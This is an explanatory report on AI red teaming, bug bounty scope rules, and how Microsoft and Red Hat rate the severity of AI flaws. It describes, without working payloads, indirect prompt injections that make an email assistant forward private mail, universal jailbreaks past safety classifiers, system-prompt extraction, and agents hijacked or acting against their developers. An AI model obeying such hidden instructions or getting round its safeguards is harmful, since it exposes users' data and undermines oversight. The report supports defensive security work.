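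The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), to 16 tactics and 101 techniques by August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel. Much of the new material concerns agents, including ways to poison an agent's memory or smuggle data out through its tools. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a joint project between MITRE and companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. The project has also produced guidance for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

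These totals count descriptions of attacks, so they don't measure how many attacks take place. A technique gets one entry whether criminals use it every day or a researcher has made it work once.

### What 99 and 69 papers cover

Conventional red teams usually build a threat model. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often do not, based on a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones.

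The AI papers all described attacks on AI components, but left out preparation, scanning and attacks on ordinary software. They also left out vulnerability analysis, the step between scanning a system and exploiting it. The conventional papers covered the stages of an attack better but included no attacks on AI.

Some of these striking figures were almost bound to come out this way, because a paper about an AI red team almost by definition describes an attack on AI. Researchers also write up what is new, so a clever jailbreak gets published and three weeks of negotiating permissions with a legal department does not, even if both were good work.

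A count of papers is also a poor measure of how much testing happens. One Microsoft paper drew on dozens of operations, including the FFmpeg case, in which the testers scanned and then exploited ordinary software. The review found neither stage in any of the 99 AI papers, yet at least one AI red team does this work. Sinha and several of the same co-authors also carried out the original review, so it is not independent support for their position.

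The comparison is better evidence about what the two groups write for each other. A newcomer who studied AI red teaming from those 99 papers would learn many ways to attack a model but very little about choosing an attacker to imitate.

### One field or two

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of conventional cyber red teaming. Conventional teams have spent decades developing threat models, rules of engagement, tools and procedures for disclosing flaws. Sinha and colleagues argue that extending this system to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than building another from scratch. They add that conventional red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and internet-connected devices.

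Some of Sinha and colleagues' examples show what AI researchers could gain from written threat models and better coordination. Critics of jailbreak research complain that researchers rarely check whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden information, and that they value small improvements in an attack's success rate above its consequences. A written threat model would expose the first problem, because an attacker who can look something up has little need for a jailbreak. In another example, researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

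Conventional teams would also gain. Most conventional testers have little experience with model failures, which are hard to predict and harder to explain. Some tests also need psychologists, chemists or virologists, whom a security team is unlikely to employ.

Those on the other side of the dispute believe that AI and ordinary software are different in kind. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and AI bug bounties with their own rules. They also worry that forcing AI red teaming into cybersecurity will impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast. CSET's work offers some support for the idea that the two activities differ. It notes that cybersecurity red teamers usually try to gain unauthorised access to a specific target, while the definition of AI red teaming is fuzzier. In 2023 it reported that some experts considered prompt attacks closer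 to stress testing than to traditional red teaming.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the systems may differ in kind but still have the same kind of vulnerabilities, since attackers will take the easiest route through either. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives this some support. It compares the mixing of instructions and data in language models to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that someone enters on a website runs as a database command.

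The reply is a convincing argument for joint testing. The scammer's email passes through a mail filter, a model and the code that displays the summary, and a team that understands only one of these will probably misjudge the danger. The reply is weaker as an argument about institutions, because a joint team could still report its findings to a separate disclosure centre for AI or enter a bounty with special rules. It also has little bearing on cases with no attacker to choose a route, such as a test of how a chatbot treats a grieving user.

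Majumdar and colleagues take a middle position. They draw on experience from cybersecurity, but want teams to combine several kinds of expertise and also study how technical and social problems interact. In practice, organisations have started to combine the work without fully merging it. Microsoft has two red teams that cooperate. MITRE built ATLAS as a separate catalogue, but the October 2026 version of ATT&CK also has new AI-related techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

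### Attacks that nobody has used yet

Sinha and colleagues want red teams to base their threat models on intelligence about real attackers and on data from the owner's systems. There is good evidence that academic researchers have often studied the wrong attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and others, who looked at 100 web pages that appeared to be attempts to fool a phishing detector. The fraudsters had cropped images, masked parts of them and stretched logos, whereas many researchers would have used gradients, which are calculations that show how small changes to an input affect a model's output. Microsoft's testers have also found that simple methods often work as well as gradients and sometimes better. Gradient methods also usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide.

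The objection to relying on threat intelligence is that it covers only past attacks that someone noticed. A team that requires a precedent for every attack will miss new ones, much as practitioners once dismissed the example of a classifier labeling a slightly altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

Attackers' methods also depend on the defences they meet. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that simple attacks were popular because jailbreaking most models took few resources when they wrote, so attackers had no reason to do anything more elaborate. If developers make the simple methods fail, a well-funded attacker may turn to methods that need more resources, and records of the simple attacks will not have prepared anyone for them. An AI agent may also act against its developers' intentions. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the nearest conventional model for this is the insider threat, in which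 a trusted employee turns on the company.

Sinha and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say teams, and researchers especially, may use speculative threat models to discover new techniques, provided the models are comprehensive and grounded in reality and testers imitate the chosen attacker accurately. This is sensible, but a team with two weeks still has to decide how much time to spend on attacks that may never happen.

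Since September 2025, MITRE's ATLAS has included labels that can help red teams decide which techniques to test. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or another demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an actual incident. It makes sense to start with the realized techniques, but testing only those would exclude attacks that have worked for other red teams on realistic systems but have not been reported in a real incident. This would be especially unwise for agents, because they have not been in use for long and the record of incidents is still short.

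## Separating security flaws from harmful content

The organisation that receives a red team's report has to decide whether each finding is a security flaw, harmful content or neither. Companies reveal most about how they decide in the rules of their *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders for reports of flaws. These rules have to be fairly specific because they determine which reports earn payment.

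*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found large differences in what they accept. Working out whether a report qualifies takes careful reading, and the answer often remains unclear. Vocabulary is part of the problem. *FLARE-AI* defines a *flaw* broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A jailbreak is clearly a flaw in this sense, because it breaks the developer's content policy. It is much less clear that a jailbreak is a "vulnerability", a term security specialists mostly use for threats to software.

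The table compares the main public programmes for AI products at three large developers. Google announced its rules in October 2025, OpenAI (2026) opened its safety programme the following March, and Anthropic published its current policy in May 2026.

| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak private data, steal a model or block other people's access to a service | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and false answers | Content problems go to the feedback button in each product |
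| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls | Jailbreaks and general breaches of content policy | Access beyond a user's permissions goes to the Security Bug Bounty, and some jailbreaks go to private campaigns |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, as well as denial of service and social engineering | Model safety problems go to a separate email address |

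All three companies would reject a report that the email assistant had written a vicious note. Google and OpenAI would consider a report that hidden instructions in a message had caused the assistant to forward private mail. Anthropic's policy has no entry for prompt injection, so a tester might have to show that the weakness was in the product's code and not only in the model's responses.

### Google's rules since 2023

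When Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bug reports that October, it already had a category between ordinary security flaws and objectionable content. The criteria extended an existing bounty for "abuse risks", which Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. One example is changing a business's rating on Google Maps with a flood of fake reviews that Google's systems miss. The feature needs better protection, but there is no broken code to repair, since people are supposed to post reviews.

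Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted some results and rejected others in each of five categories: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, manipulation of models, inputs that cause misclassification, and theft of models. A prompt injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed their account or assets. Extracting training data qualified if it revealed sensitive, non-public information, but reconstructing public text did not. Fooling a classifier qualified if the classifier was a security control that the attacker could then get past, so making an image recogniser label a panda as a gibbon would not have earned a reward.

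Google rejected jailbreaks and false answers that users produced in their own sessions. It also rejected harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as obtaining an answer available online. But an attack in the user's own session could still qualify, for example if it extracted the developer's hidden instructions and those contained sensitive information.

Rewards under the abuse rules ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on the attack's impact and probability. Findings low in both impact and probability earned public credit but no money.

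In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) write that Google received over 140 reports about generative AI in the first year and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to reduce the risk. This is similar to the rate across Google's bounties, which suggests AI reports were about as useful as others. Many researchers found problems outside the programme's scope, and Google's staff could not reproduce some of the remaining reports, so reports that did not lead to a change may still have described harmful behaviour.

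In October 2025 Google moved AI issues into their own programme. By then it had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). This total covers all of Google's bounties, so it is not directly comparable with the $50,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google staff admitting that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before the change.

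The new rules sort findings into eight categories by the damage they cause. Two are for security:

- Rogue actions, which change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact
- Theft of sensitive data

The other six are for abuse:

- Convincing phishing through Google's own sites
- Theft of a model's parameters
- Lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment
- Access to less sensitive data that should have been closed to the attacker
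- Unauthorised use of features on Google's servers
- Lasting denial of service to other users

The reward also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers. Flagship products include the AI features in Google Search, the main Workspace applications and the Gemini apps. The standard tier includes the developer tools AI Studio and Jules, and the last tier covers most other AI features. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of rogue actions in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. For theft of sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the last. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that reports of phishing and model theft earn up to $5,000, and that bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the largest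 reward to $30,000.

Google does not pay for jailbreaks or for direct prompt injections, in which the user is the attacker, but it can pay for an *indirect* prompt injection that has a security effect on a victim. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, describes the scope as including data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect injection. Press reports have blurred this distinction. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions without saying which kind. OODAloop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* makes the opposite mistake, saying that Google pays for prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The OODAloop article does mention a good example of indirect injection, in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open someone's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

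Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback button instead. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a reasonable argument for a different form, but it does not explain why Google couldn't also pay for the best reports submitted through it.

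### OpenAI's two public programmes

OpenAI long excluded model behaviour from its bug bounty. In earlier rules, it argued that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It would pay for a problem with a response's content only if the problem also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI launched on 25 March 2026, pays for some problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It has three main areas:

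- **Agents.** A report qualifies if an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, causing it to leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. Other harmful actions by agents can qualify if the harm is plausible and material.
- **Proprietary information.** OpenAI accepts model responses that reveal its proprietary information about reasoning, and flaws that expose other company secrets.
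- **Accounts and the platform.** Examples include getting around controls on automated use, manipulating the signals that OpenAI uses to judge whether an account is trustworthy, and evading a ban.

A flaw that gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions belongs in OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty. The company's safety and security teams both review submissions and may move them between the two programmes, so a report sent to the wrong one should still reach the right team.

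The choice of programme can greatly affect the reward. The safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security programme already paid up to $100,000, and OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

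Google and OpenAI also label the same attack differently. If an attacker uses hidden instructions to steal mail from a flagship Google product, Google classes the theft as a security issue and pays up to $15,000. OpenAI classes the hijacking of an agent as a safety issue and pays up to $7,500. Microsoft's red team uses "safety" for harmful content, but OpenAI's safety programme excludes most harmful content and accepts data theft. The programme names are a poor guide, so comparing the companies requires looking at the damage an attack does.

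OpenAI has paid few safety rewards. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* counted two in the first few days, compared with 417 over the life of the security programme. A later essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counts six, with an average of $250 over the preceding three months. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems are most likely already fairly robust, but notes that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

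### Where companies do pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but pays for some of them privately. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first *universal jailbreak* of GPT-5.5, meaning a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions. In July, OpenAI turned this campaign into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

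Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is similar. It pays up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around its models, and reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants receive free access to a model and a set of harmful questions to test. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in several high-risk fields.

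Both programmes require an application and a non-disclosure agreement. At Anthropic, participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic's public bounty, however, supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. Secrecy is easier to justify for biology, where a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the safeguards work.

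Other organisations pay for a wider range of jailbreaks. Mozilla's 0DIN programme accepts them and sorts them by effect. According to 0DIN's *Program Scope*, an attack that affects only a model's output belongs under "Models", while a prompt injection that causes an application to read, write or run something without authorisation belongs under "Apps". The programme's rewards range from $500 to $15,000. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public red teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

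### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

An organisation can also judge a finding against the promises in a model's documentation, without first deciding whether the finding concerns security or content. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the results when volunteers and researchers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and responses. Any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope counted as a flaw.

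The organisers deliberately wrote documentation that no model could live up to, presenting OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and WildGuard as a barrier to harmful ones. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, then judged whether the problem in each report was significant, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the documentation. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

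The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common fault was that a participant gave one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. A single bad response from a model may be a fluke, so the panel wanted evidence of a pattern.

During the first day the panel introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, to recognise single prompts while still encouraging people to look for patterns. But people could produce individual jailbreaks in bulk, and the panel soon received a flood of them. At the end of the day it stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel first rejected his single prompts, and again when it made this change. After several discussions with the panel, he demonstrated systematic failures,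 and he earned $2,350 in all.

The panel also had trouble deciding what counted as harmful. Whether the model should have refused a request sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Some images or statements are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Keeping security reports separate has a practical advantage because the theft of private mail, for example, is easier to judge. Investigators can check whether the mail left the inbox.

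Some apparent failures of the model came from the system around it. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with extra instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. The panel discovered this while reviewing reports and concluded that this design had made jailbreaks easier. A tester who saw only the final answer could not have known which component had failed.

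The main weakness of judging a model against its documentation is that the owner can get rid of a flaw by changing the documentation. One policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the panel responded by stating that the model was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. That seems optimistic, because the change did not alter OLMo itself and does not help people who never read the documentation.

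It was also a small event where experts could explain the rules in person. McGregor and colleagues think an online programme would need clearer instructions and a way to screen out people with a record of poor reports.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's bounty. One is that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. This reasoning is sensible for a vicious note that the user asked for, but not for instructions for a biological weapon, whose victims would be people who had never used the product. Companies also pay for some attacks that stay within the attacker's own session. Google paid for attacks that exposed hidden instructions containing sensitive information, and OpenAI pays for responses that reveal its proprietary information. In these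 cases the company is the victim and can see what it has lost.

Duplicates are a more practical problem. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its staff would have to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks were the same. The flood of $50 claims at DEF CON shows how quickly this could become unmanageable. The DEF CON panel partly solved the problem by requiring a general failure. OpenAI and Anthropic do much the same when they pay for universal jailbreaks and test them on a fixed set of questions. Staff still have to decide what is new, but they should have fewer reports to compare, since a method that works on every question is harder to find than a prompt that works once.

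Brown and Jaycox also say that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully preventing them may be impossible. If so, an open bounty could cost a great deal without making the model much safer. Reviewing reports is also expensive, especially now that AI can write them. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports about its products through its separate bounty for open-source software. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that technology companies say poorly researched AI-generated reports are making real vulnerabilities harder to find. People could use chatbots to generate jailbreak reports just as easily.

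However, Google pays for reports of indirect prompt injections, which may also be endless because models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. A developer can often prevent the damage from an injection without fixing the model, for example by blocking it from emailing strangers. With a jailbreak, the damage is the text itself, so the developer has to filter that text or retrain the model. Google's argument is therefore more convincing as a point about what its engineers can fix than about how many jailbreaks exist.

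Researchers have repeatedly asked Google to widen the scope. Brown and Jaycox summarise the message as "do more", and in 2024 they said Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and work out how to measure and compare them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls for every company to pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It points out that a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once.

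Google has good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak prompt, but it could still reward general methods of obtaining dangerous information. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can do this with a fixed test, although their continuing programmes cover only biology. A similar programme for cyberattacks would meet the strongest part of the researchers' request without requiring staff to review thousands of rude replies.

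### Ineligible findings can still be serious

A company may consider a finding harmful even if it refuses to pay for it. Brown and Jaycox write that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that Google is constantly working on better defences. OpenAI's public bounty pays nothing for a jailbreak, but its private programme offers $50,000 for one that defeats its biological safeguards. That is more than the usual maximum base reward for a critical security flaw in ChatGPT.

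Some ordinary security flaws are ineligible as well. Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about, however serious they are. Anthropic says it will probably close many reports about ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it is already working on a broader fix. Such a bypass could let the agent run commands the user has not approved. OpenAI may pay for harms outside its listed categories, but only if the researcher can suggest specific, practical fixes, so a dangerous problem that nobody knows how to fix might earn nothing.

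Unpaid reporting channels can be confusing. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right one. They say this confusion contributes to people posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the person who found it usually has to report it to each company separately.

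An owner who hires a red team also has to be careful about copying a bounty's exclusions. Anthropic excludes denial of service, social engineering and compromises involving an insider. These exclusions make sense for strangers testing a live service, since they could disrupt it or deceive its staff. A hired team can test these attacks on a separate copy or under agreed limits. If the email assistant's owner copied Anthropic's list, the red team would not check whether a dishonest junior employee could read the finance director's mail.

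## Rating severity by the kind of damage

After an organisation accepts a finding as a security flaw, it has to decide how urgently to fix it. Many software companies look up the flaw in a *rating table*, where each row gives a level, such as Critical or Low, for a type of flaw and its consequence. Microsoft calls its rating tables "bug bars" and has separate ones for Windows, online services and AI systems.

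Microsoft rates flaws as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In its table for online services, it promises always to prioritize Critical and Important flaws. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft also promises to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, for critical flaws in cloud services, even if customers have nothing to install. Since most AI assistants run in the cloud, customers may never hear about a flaw that Microsoft rates Important and fixes on its own servers. According to Microsoft's general definitions, which the security company Tripwire reproduces, a Moderate rating means that something such as a login requirement already reduces the impact considerably.

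### Microsoft's AI table since 2019

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), including Siva Kumar of the AI red team, wrote a supplement to Microsoft's ordinary bug bar. It covers only deliberate attacks and lists nine threats to machine learning, from poisoned training data to coloured light that stops a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. The list now has no severity levels and refers readers to a later table.

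Microsoft announced that table in August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* describes three families of flaw:

- **Inference manipulation** changes a model's response without changing the model. It covers prompt injection, which Microsoft then called command injection, and *input perturbation*, another name for evasion attacks.
- **Model manipulation** is tampering with training, for example by poisoning the data. A researcher had to show that the effect survived in the finished model.
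- **Inferential information disclosure** means using a model's answers to work out something hidden, such as its training records or its parameters.

These families supplement Microsoft's ordinary categories. If someone copies a model's parameters from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft applies its existing rating for information disclosure, because the person did not infer anything from the model's answers.

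Microsoft has since renamed the table *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The version online in June 2026 adds a list of content problems and removes model manipulation without explanation. Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws that the table leaves out, so it could still rate a report of poisoned training data, but the researcher could not predict the rating.

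### Rating the email assistant attack

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it achieves and whether the victim has to do anything. Applied to the scammer's email, the current rows give these results:

| What the hidden instructions cause | What the victim does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forwards private mail to a stranger | Nothing beyond asking for a summary | Critical |
| The assistant performs a privileged action in the victim's name | Nothing beyond asking for a summary | Critical |
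| The assistant shows a link that sends private mail to a stranger | Clicks the link | Important |
| The summary contains something false | Reads it | No security level |

The two Critical ratings assume that asking for a summary doesn't count as "user interaction". Microsoft's example of no interaction is "zero click" and its example of some interaction is "one or more clicks", so it's unclear how typed requests count. Treating the request as normal use seems right, because nobody can use the assistant without asking it for something. The Critical row is also the obvious place for ReLeak, a set of three similar zero-click methods of stealing data through Microsoft Copilot, reported in December in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

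Microsoft uses the same rows for input perturbation. If a doctored image caused the assistant to leak the mail, the rating would be the same as if hidden text in an email had caused the leak.

The vicious note to a colleague gets no severity level. Microsoft decides only whether a content problem is in scope for investigation, taking into account how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. Its categories of content problem include hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A product team therefore can't use the table to rank the note against a rare theft of mail or against weapons instructions.

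Microsoft may eventually be able to rank some of these problems. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed an industry framework for scoring jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others.

### How the kind of data changes the rating

Microsoft rates inferential disclosure by how sensitive the hidden information is, using the four data classes from its online services table. Highly Confidential data includes payment and customer data, and Confidential data includes private source code. General data is business data not meant for the public, such as postcodes not linked to a person. Public data includes open-source code and published financial reports.

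| What the attacker infers | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| An entire training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
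| The model's architecture or parameters | Critical | Important | Low |

Suppose the email assistant's developer trained its model on customers' messages. If an attacker can reconstruct one of those messages from the model's answers, the flaw is Important. If the developer trained it only on published press releases, the same flaw is Low, because the attacker could have read them anyway. Similarly, stealing a model by building a working copy from its answers is Critical if the model is confidential and Low if anyone can download it.

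These ratings apply only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient" level of confidence or accuracy, but Microsoft gives no figure. A researcher who reconstructs a message with a third of the words wrong has to guess whether the reconstruction qualifies.

The classes are also debatable. Microsoft lists real-time location data as General, which seems too low if the data locates an identifiable person, although Microsoft allows case-by-case exceptions.

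Microsoft's tables also rate the exposure of the same data differently. In the online services table, a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data is Critical. In the AI table, reconstructing the same data from a model is at most Important. The difference has some justification, since an attacker may get only a few records from a model but a whole database from a server. However, neither row mentions the number of records, and a customer whose payment details leak has the same problem in both cases. Stealing a confidential model, which mainly hurts the company that owns it, ranks higher than reconstructing a customer's record.

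### Secrets in system prompts

A *system prompt* is the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In 2023 Microsoft treated extracting one as a vulnerability and rated its severity by how sensitive the prompt was. In the current table, extraction "is not considered to be a vulnerability". One column heading still includes the data classification of system prompts, apparently left over from the older version.

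According to the security company TecnetOne, an engineer named John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, including prompt injections that revealed the system prompt. Microsoft rejected all four under its bug bar because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so he thought the problem was Microsoft's controls rather than a limitation of all language models.

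Microsoft's rule is reasonable for most system prompts. People have extracted many of them, and revealing an instruction to be polite harms nobody. The objection is that developers also put other things in prompts. TecnetOne cites OWASP's view that an exposed prompt becomes a real risk if it contains sensitive data or if the product relies on it to enforce security.

Suppose the email assistant's developer has put the mail server password in the system prompt. Read literally, Microsoft's rule gives no rating to extracting the prompt, though using the password to open someone's mailbox would fall under an ordinary category. A tester would then have to use the password to prove that the finding matters, which the rules of engagement may forbid. Google's 2023 exception for instructions containing sensitive information avoided this problem.

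### Red Hat's four levels

Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has a much shorter table for flaws in the AI models it supplies:

| Level | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|
| Critical | Easily reading, changing or deleting other users' data, or performing a privileged action for another user, without user interaction |
| Important | The same, but with user interaction |
| Moderate | Making the model unavailable through its normal interface, or stealing other users' data from the model |
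| Low | Poisoning the model through hostile fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples |

Red Hat and Microsoft would therefore give the theft of mail the same ratings, but they differ on attacks against the model itself. Red Hat rates stealing another user's confidential data from a model as Moderate, while Microsoft rates extracting another user's confidential input as Important. Red Hat does rate poisoning, but its rating of Low seems too lenient for a coding model that many companies use to write software.

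Both tables have overlapping rows, so two careful people could use the same table and rate a flaw differently. In Red Hat's table, stealing a user's data from the model without any action by that user seems to fit both Critical and Moderate. Microsoft's published example of an Important flaw is a crafted question that causes the model to reveal another user's confidential input. That could equally be described as a prompt injection that takes another user's data without a click, which Microsoft rates Critical.

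Red Hat rates the flaw, not the current threat, so the level stays the same if someone releases a working attack. This makes old and new ratings comparable, but customers have to look elsewhere to find out whether criminals are using the flaw. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it sets a level, but its public records list actual exploitation separately from severity. Customers need to know both severity and actual exploitation, since a Moderate flaw that criminals are using today may deserve attention before a Critical one that nobody has exploited.

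### Speed, shared language and consistency

A rating table is quick to use. For a prompt injection, Microsoft's staff mainly need to know what the attacker gained and whether the victim had to act. They don't need to estimate the probability or cost of a breach, both of which would be hard to estimate for a product that thousands of companies use in different ways.

A published table also helps the people who report flaws. When Microsoft (2023) released its online services table, it said it wanted to give outside researchers and its own engineers "a common language". A researcher can use the table to predict a rating before sending a report and, if Microsoft disagrees, argue about a particular row. NetSPI, a security testing company that helped Microsoft build a framework for testing its AI products, says that gauging severity would have been impossible without a framework. NetSPI sells this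 kind of work, so it has an interest in saying this, but a tester who works for several product teams does need a common standard.

Microsoft's public record gives reason to doubt that this method produces consistent ratings, which should be another of its advantages. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record for SearchLeak, a flaw that let an attacker steal mail through Copilot. It rates the flaw Critical and lists user interaction as required, though the AI table would rate such a flaw Important. Microsoft gave the same combination to CoSnitch, another Copilot flaw, in August 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's data, lists a third case from that year. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a Copilot flaw that also needed user interaction but was rated Important, as expected.

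In STAR Labs' copies, the Important flaw was easier to exploit than the Critical one, so ease of exploitation doesn't explain the difference in their ratings. The records don't include a reason, but Microsoft may have applied its online services table to the Critical flaws, since exposure of highly confidential data is often Critical under that table.

These four cases can't show how often Microsoft departs from its AI table. Microsoft promises CVEs for critical cloud flaws, so one-click flaws that it rated Important may be missing from the public record. The one flaw rated Important among the four probably has a CVE because it affected phone and computer apps that needed updates.

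### A single click as protection

The AI table lowers the rating from Critical to Important if the victim has to click even once. United Nations University points out that SearchLeak, CoSnitch and an earlier Copilot flaw called Reprompt each needed only one click on a harmless-looking link. SearchLeak's link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so an employee trained to check where links lead would have found nothing wrong. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that filters were unlikely to flag it for the same reason.

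Neither publication criticises the table for this, but Microsoft's own rules for Windows make the AI rule look lenient. In the Windows table, Microsoft lowers some ratings from Critical to Important only for "extensive" user interaction, such as typing in a web address or clicking through a warning. Clicking a link in an email doesn't count, so a Windows flaw that lets an attacker run programs after one such click can remain Critical. Microsoft says it considers interaction because attacks spread more slowly when people have to take part. That is a good reason to treat a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, as more urgent, but a weaker reason when the attacker wants one finance director's mail and can keep sending links until the director clicks one.

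The AI table also counts two very different actions as user interaction: clicking an ordinary link, and approving a box that shows exactly which message the assistant is about to send and to whom. The approval box gives the user a real chance to stop the attack, while the ordinary link gives almost none.

A vendor can even reject a finding because the damage depends on a user's decision. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a prompt injection in a coding assistant that the vendor did not accept as a security issue. The vendor argued that Workspace Trust, a feature that asks programmers whether they trust a folder, should prevent the damage. That argument may be fair if people read the question carefully, but programmers who open unfamiliar code every day probably get used to clicking yes.

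### Chains of small flaws

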